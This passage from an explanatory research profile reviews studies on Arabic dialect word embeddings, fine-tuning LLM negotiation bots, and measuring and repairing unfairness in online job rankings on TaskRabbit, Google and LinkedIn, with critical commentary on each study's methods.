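Two pairs with the same relation make a question. In Lebanese, for example, "spoon" is to "two spoons" as "corridor" (كوريدور) is to what? The answer is "two corridors" (كوريدورين). If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the embeddings of the three given words, the program calculates

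$$t = b - a + c$$

and looks for the word whose embedding points in the direction closest to $t$. Because Arabic attaches words such as "the" and "her" to nouns, the exact answer may come just behind another form of the same word. Abdul-Mageed and colleagues therefore also checked whether it was among the closest five or ten.

They tested two existing models, trained on about 5.8 billion words of Standard Arabic, and four new ones trained on tweets. The table shows the better Standard Arabic model and the Twitter model that did best overall:

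| Dialect | Standard Arabic, first guess | Twitter, first guess | Standard Arabic, top ten | Twitter, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algerian | 3.4% | 3.9% | 10.8% | 15.0% |
| Egyptian | 2.1% | 4.3% | 9.0% | 16.0% |
| Lebanese | 6.7% | 5.3% | 15.5% | 17.9% |
| Syrian | 1.9% | 3.1% | 6.2% | 13.0% |
| Tunisian | 2.6% | 2.5% | 10.8% | 12.1% |

Training on tweets helped, especially for Syrian, but both models answered fewer than one question in five correctly, even with ten guesses. The Standard Arabic model had the best first-guess score of all six models on Lebanese, although the authors write that one of their own models always came first. A Twitter model trained on more data, with a vocabulary of about 930,000 words, generally did worse than the one in the table, which had a vocabulary of about 203,000 words but was trained on tweets with more consistent spelling.

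Accuracy varied a lot between relations. With ten guesses, the Twitter model in the table found 61% of Egyptian plurals but only 14% of Egyptian opposites. It found 6% of Lebanese duals, the group that includes the corridor question. Abdul-Mageed and colleagues call plurals the hardest relation, but their scores show the opposite, and they probably meant duals. Duals are hard partly because speakers can express "two" in several ways. Algerian often uses a separate word for "pair", and a model that only stores single words has no entry for such a phrase.

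The scores may even be too high. According to the paper, a question counts as wrong if any of its words is missing from the model. But if all questions counted, the Egyptian scores for the six relations would average about 9% on the first guess, not the 4.3% in the table. The scores seem to be percentages of only the questions whose words the model knew. In that case, each model's score covers a different set of questions, and the share of all questions answered correctly is lower.

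The missing words still matter, because a tool that uses embeddings like these ignores any dialect word outside its vocabulary, however important the word is to the sentence. A tool for sorting messages or judging their credibility could work well on news text but fail on a Syrian post whose main point depends on such a word. Newer language models split unfamiliar words into smaller pieces and use the surrounding text, so the DiaLex scores don't measure how well those models handle dialects.

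### Bots that haggle

The last two Arabic papers, both from 2024, are about programs that negotiate. One compares bots built on large language models with an older design, a sequence-to-sequence network. Such a network learns to turn one string of words into another, here an offer into a reply, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for good deals. The other, *Enhancing LLM-based Arabic Negotiation by Fine Tuning on Dialogue Shortcomings* (Abu Adla, Hajj and colleagues, 2024), concentrates on fixing the language models' mistakes.

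They first had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo play both sides of a negotiation game. Two characters, Amani and Samir, had to divide a book, three hats and a ball that they valued differently. Over ten runs, the model made mistakes in arithmetic and reasoning and mixed up masculine and feminine pronouns. The team then had the larger GPT-4 write 1,400 Arabic negotiations, many designed to target these weaknesses, and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 of them.

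On the other 400 scenarios, the retrained model's dialogues ended in a deal slightly more often than GPT-4's did (p = 0.023). Its pronouns were consistent throughout and its arithmetic was mostly right. It also stuck to the scenario better than the original model, which had switched to dollars when haggling over a suit priced in Saudi riyals.

GPT-4 wrote the training and test dialogues and also did much of the grading, so a mistake it tends to miss could have gone unnoticed at every stage. The paper treats longer dialogues as a sign of more sophisticated bargaining, but the extra length could just as well be padding. The retrained model also wrote both the buyer's and the seller's lines, and it can reach a deal with itself much more easily than with a person who wants a lower price and can walk away.

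## Measuring fairness in online job rankings

On the job platform TaskRabbit, customers hire workers for jobs such as cleaning and furniture assembly. A search there returns a ranked list of workers, much as a search engine returns a ranked list of facts. Since 2019, Elbassuoni and Sihem Amer-Yahia, a research director at the French national research centre CNRS, have studied whether the formulas job platforms use for such rankings disadvantage some groups of workers, and which groups.

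Finding the groups to compare is the harder part. *Exploring Fairness of Ranking in Online Job Marketplaces* (Elbassuoni, Amer-Yahia and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a formula that could treat men and women alike but rank older Asian Americans below younger white Americans. Most earlier researchers picked the groups in advance or used a single trait such as ethnicity. Elbassuoni and colleagues use a program to search combinations of traits for the division of the workforce with the largest gaps between groups.

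### Finding the largest gap

The method separates two kinds of information about a worker. Protected attributes, such as gender, age and ethnicity, define the groups. Observed attributes, such as reputation or the result of a language test, go into the scoring function, the formula that gives each worker $w$ a number:

$$f(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i b_i$$

Here $b_i$ is the worker's value on the $i$-th observed attribute, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight that the person hiring puts on it. Gender does not appear in the formula, but men and women can still get different scores if an attribute in the formula, such as reputation, differs between them.

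Take four invented workers:

| Worker | Score | Gender | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Male | English |
| B | 0.7 | Male | Arabic |
| C | 0.5 | Female | Arabic |
| D | 0.3 | Female | English |

To compare two groups, the program uses the earth mover's distance (EMD), the average amount by which scores must shift to turn one group's distribution into the other's. For two groups of the same size $n$, this means pairing the best score $a_1$ in one group with the best score $b_1$ in the other, the second best with the second best, and so on:

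$$EMD = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|a_i - b_i|$$

Dividing the workers by gender gives {0.9, 0.7} and {0.5, 0.3}. Both scores have to shift by 0.4, so the distance is 0.4. Dividing them by language gives {0.9, 0.3} and {0.7, 0.5}, and the distance is 0.2.

If there are more than two groups, the program averages the distance over every pair. For a division $P$ into groups $p_1, \dots, p_k$,

$$unfairness(P,f) = \underset{i,j}{avg}\; EMD(h(p_i,f), h(p_j,f))$$

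where $h(p_i,f)$ is a histogram of the scores in group $p_i$. The aim is to find the division with the highest value, on the condition that every worker belongs to exactly one group.

The histograms sort scores into bins of equal width, which can hide differences. The example gives the same result with five bins. With only two bins, and 0.5 counted in the upper one, both divisions come out at 0.25, so the program could not distinguish between them.

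The number of possible divisions grows exponentially with the number of attribute values. A program that tried them all had not finished after two days with six attributes, so Elbassuoni and colleagues wrote two shortcuts. The first, "balanced", divides everyone by the attribute with the largest gap, then divides every group again by the attribute with the next largest gap, and stops when another division would not raise the average distance. In the example, it divides by gender and then stops, because adding language would leave four groups of one person each, with an average distance of 0.33. The second, "unbalanced", handles each group separately, so it can divide the men by language and leave the women as one group.

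The language division also shows a problem with the measure. English and Arabic speakers both average 0.6, yet the distance between them is 0.2, only because the English speakers' scores are more spread out. The distance also doesn't show which group is worse off. It would be 0.4 between men and women whichever group had the lower scores, so someone still has to look at the scores to find out.

### Simulated workers

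Elbassuoni and colleagues tested the shortcuts on simulated workforces of 500 and 7,300 people, the larger being an estimate of how many workers are active on Amazon Mechanical Turk at any time. Each simulated worker had six protected attributes and two observed ones, a language test and an approval rate, all filled in at random. The team then wrote some scoring functions that discriminate on purpose. These are some of the average distances for 7,300 workers, including those from a simple method that divides by all six attributes at once:

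| Scoring function | Balanced | Unbalanced | All attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random data, both observed attributes | 0.151–0.163 | 0.151–0.162 | 0.151–0.163 |
| Random data, one observed attribute | 0.210–0.211 | 0.208–0.209 | 0.210–0.211 |
| Men above 0.8, women below 0.2 | 0.800 | 0.040 | 0.420 |
| Biased by gender and country | 0.427 | 0.164 | 0.368 |

Balanced correctly divides the workers on the biased functions, by gender alone in the first case and by gender and country in the second, but it is slow, taking up to about 1.6 hours. Unbalanced fails badly on the simplest case, where it keeps dividing when it should stop. An average as low as 0.040 is possible if a program leaves one sex whole and splits the other into many groups, because nearly every pair then compares two groups of the same sex.

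The random rows matter more for anyone who wants to use the method, because they show unfairness of 0.15 to 0.21 even though nobody added bias to that data. Elbassuoni and colleagues conclude from these rows that a formula with fewer observed attributes is more likely to be unfair, because it is more likely to correlate with a protected attribute by accident.

The results probably have a simpler explanation, which is that the measure was picking up the ordinary spread of scores between individuals. The programs mostly ended up dividing workers by every protected attribute, which with 500 workers leaves many groups of one person. The average distance between groups is then roughly the difference between two workers picked at random. If scores are spread evenly between 0.25 and 1, that difference averages 0.25. If each score is the mean of two such numbers, the spread is narrower and the difference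 averages 0.175. The results for 500 workers are close to these figures, at 0.243 to 0.257 with one observed attribute and 0.177 to 0.179 for the lowest results with two. A gap of 0.2 on a real platform would therefore mean little until someone had shuffled the protected attributes among the workers at random and measured the gap that this produces.

### TaskRabbit and Google

The team said it would use real data next. A 30-page journal version, "Fairness of Scoring in Online Job Marketplaces", followed in 2020. Amer-Yahia (2020) described a test of the search for the most unfair division on TaskRabbit in a talk at Simon Fraser University, *Humans in Online Job Markets*. The test covered 2,182 workers and 287 queries for the 20 most popular services in 45 American cities. The team assigned gender and ethnicity from profile pictures and did not use reviews, badges or hourly rates.

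For the 89 queries that Amer-Yahia reports under gender, men made up 83% of the top 50. That is probably less skewed than it sounds, since men were 75% of the workers in the TaskRabbit data that the team used later. Amer-Yahia also reports that all 112 queries in another set "returned white taskers in the top-50". This is a striking result if it means that only white workers appeared, but an expected one if it means that at least some did, since about two-thirds of the site's workers are white.

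*Fairness in Online Jobs* (Amer-Yahia, Elbassuoni and colleagues, 2020) is the larger study. It extends the method to Google's job search, which ranks jobs, to test whether different people see different ones. The data dates from June to August 2019. On TaskRabbit, the team collected every job on offer in 56 cities, covering 3,311 workers and 5,361 combinations of job and place. For Google, they used the ten highest and ten lowest of those combinations.

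This time the team gave each group its own unfairness value for each query and location. The program compares a group only with its "variants", groups that differ from it in one attribute. For Black women these are Black men, Asian women and white women. In an example from Amer-Yahia's talk, the distances for home cleaning in San Francisco are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.4, and the value for Black women is their average:

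$$\frac{0.5+0.25+0.4}{3} \approx 0.38$$

Google has no worker scores to compare, so the team used a Jaccard measure, which depends on how many results two lists have in common. It can show that Black women and Asian women saw different jobs, but not whether one group's jobs were worse.

With a value for every group, query and location, a user can ask which groups a site treats least equally, which jobs are fairest to Asian men, or where the gap between two groups differs from the general pattern. There can be very many combinations, so the program adapts a method by computer scientist Ronald Fagin that saves time by stopping early, much as Elbassuoni's doctoral search engine did.

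The measure doesn't show direction, which is a bigger problem here than in the four-worker example. A group far above its variants scores as high as one far below them, so a list of the groups for which a site is "most unfair" could include groups it favours. The team also used a second measure on TaskRabbit, exposure, which accounts for how much less attention lower positions get.

The same work led to two related projects. *FaiRank* (Ghizzawi, Marinescu and colleagues, 2019), whose authors include Elbassuoni and Amer-Yahia, presents an interactive system for exploring the fairness of job rankings. *Fairness in Online Jobs* (Gizzawi, 2020), an AUB thesis advised by Elbassuoni, has the same title as the conference paper and develops the same framework.

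### Choosing fairer jobs

Measuring a gap does not by itself help the workers ranked lowest. The 2019 paper listed "repairing" bias as future work. Amer-Yahia, Elbassuoni and colleagues (2021) studied both measurement and repair in *Quantifying and Addressing Ranking Disparity in Human-Powered Data Acquisition*, this time for data that people supply, as on crowdsourcing sites.

In 2023 Elbassuoni, Amer-Yahia and four co-authors tried another approach, which leaves the rankings alone and helps people choose between platforms. Their framework starts from a fairness value $f(j,p,g)$ between 0 and 1 for each job $j$, platform $p$ and group $g$, with 1 the fairest. A worker belongs to several groups at once. An Asian woman, for example, counts as Asian, as a woman and as an Asian woman. The program takes the lowest of the three values, and looks for the set $S$ of $k$ job–platform pairs with the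 highest total:

$$\underset{S}{\operatorname{argmax}} \sum_{(j,p)\in S}\; \min_{g \in G} f(j,p,g), \qquad |S| = k$$

If a cleaning job has values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 for the worker's three groups, it counts as 0.4. A second version adds a minimum for total pay. Two more are for employers who want to place a set of jobs as fairly as possible within either one overall budget or a separate budget for each platform. The pay and budget versions resemble the knapsack problem, the puzzle of packing the most value under a weight limit, and no known method solves them quickly in every case. For the hardest version, quick approximate methods came within 2% of the best answer on average.

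The team needed to compare several platforms but had data from only one, so it made eight artificial platforms by resampling the TaskRabbit workers in different proportions. It then looked up the five fairest options for six job seekers, one for each combination of two genders and three ethnicities. Cleaning in London was in every seeker's top five, as were two of the artificial platforms, one with equal numbers of men and women and one with 70% men. The original TaskRabbit, with 75% men, was not in any seeker's top five.

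That last contrast is hard to explain as a difference in fairness, because the two platforms draw on the same pool of workers and have nearly the same share of men. The team points out that the shares differ for individual jobs. For packing for a move in Raleigh, men are 83% of the workers on TaskRabbit and 75% on the resampled platform. But the resampling produced those differences, so the results partly reflect which workers happened to be drawn. Chance has a larger effect when a job has few workers, and on the platform that did worst, most of the 20 jobs had fewer than five.

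The team also found that choosing from all nine platforms gave a higher total than choosing from any one of them. A lower total was hardly possible, since the best five options on any single platform are also available when choosing from all nine.

Following the advice may not improve a worker's chance of being hired. A high value means that the ranking treats the worker's groups much like others, but a fair ranking with 200 competitors may offer worse odds than a somewhat unfair one with three.

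### Does a gap mean discrimination?

Suppose the two men in the example have done a hundred jobs each and the two women ten each. The gap of 0.4 may then reflect experience, and many people would not call it unfair. In *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace*, Yu and Saint-Jacques (2022) address this objection by testing whether equally qualified candidates get equal opportunity. The test is meant to separate bias in the algorithm from inequality in society and prejudice among the platform's users. They used it to check two of LinkedIn's algorithms for gender bias.

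This is a better test of whether the software is at fault, but it depends on a fair measure of qualification. Reviews are an obvious candidate on freelancing sites, but *Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment* (He, Deng and colleagues, 2025) discusses research indicating that workers from some gender and racial groups may get worse reviews for equal qualifications. If the test treats two workers with the same rating as equally qualified, it will miss bias in the ratings. The method of Elbassuoni and colleagues would detect the resulting gap but couldn't identify its cause.

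They define unfairness as unequal treatment by the scoring function and leave it to the worker, employer or platform to decide what to do about it. In the 2020 talk, Amer-Yahia listed both explaining discrimination and repairing it as open questions. The method is most useful for deciding where to investigate, provided someone checks whether the gaps could be due to chance.

Even a successful repair to a ranking may not change who gets hired. *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (2020) describes an experiment with TaskRabbit data in which 1,079 people played the part of employers. Participants generally selected more candidates from under-represented groups when those candidates were moved up the list, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the kind of job and on the candidates' profiles. The result supports the concern about position behind this line of research, though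 an employer who prefers men for a certain job can still pass over the women at the top.

Recent work on LinkedIn shows how hard it is to fix unfair rankings. In 2019, LinkedIn described DetGreedy, a method that keeps each group's share of the ranking close to its share of the candidates retrieved for a search. If women are 30% of those candidates, the first ten places should include three women and the first five should include one or two. For *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2026) collected rankings of about 26,000 candidates from 78 queries and found minority groups under-represented in the early ranks for many of the queries. Some groups' positions also changed more from day to day than others', which matters if a recruiter returns to a search later in the week.

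The audit has its own limits. Behzad and colleagues used a cheaper version of the recruiting tool, which shows only people within three steps of the account holder in the network. They inferred gender mostly from first names, and their labels matched a manual check of 5,700 profiles 95% of the time. They also point out that some imbalance near the top may be impossible to remove. For example, only one person can be ranked first.

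DetGreedy requires groups that do not overlap, and its mathematical guarantee holds for at most three groups, so it is a poor fit for the problem Elbassuoni and colleagues set out to solve. In that problem, the worst gap may affect a combination such as older Asian women. A platform could find such a gap with their search but still have no simple way to close it.

Job seekers also worry about things that neither method measures. Elbassuoni and his colleagues searched 216,441 posts from a Reddit forum about jobs for complaints about fairness. People wrote about discrimination over traits that the law does not protect, biased treatment by employers, misjudged qualifications and the imbalance of power between applicants and employers. People who post on Reddit do not represent all job seekers, but their complaints include many problems that a fair ranking would not fix. An audit can compare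 only traits that someone has recorded or guessed, and it examines only the ranking, not how employers treat applicants afterwards.

### The future of work

Elbassuoni has also co-written two group papers on working life more broadly. "Ethical Challenges in the Future of Work" (2019) has five authors, all of whom also co-wrote "Making AI Machines Work for Humans in FoW" (future of work) in 2020. The second paper has 29 authors, so it is weak evidence of Elbassuoni's own views.

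In the 2020 talk, Amer-Yahia, the paper's first author, summarised its position that online labour markets tend to treat people as low-level parts serving larger AI goals, for instance as labellers of images. The group wants workers to be able to get help from both people and machines, learn new skills and feel safe. The talk also covered open questions that, according to its notice, came from a workshop on the future of work in Shonan a year earlier. The challenges Amer-Yahia lists include training people for new jobs and letting workers move between platforms. The 2023 framework would make moving more useful, but advice about the fairest platform is of little use to someone who would lose years of reviews by switching.

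Elbassuoni's known public talks are the 2024 Paris talk on fake news and Faculti's 2022 interview *Fairness of scoring in online job marketplaces*, which is about the 2020 journal paper. Both cover Elbassuoni's own research, not AI risk or regulation.
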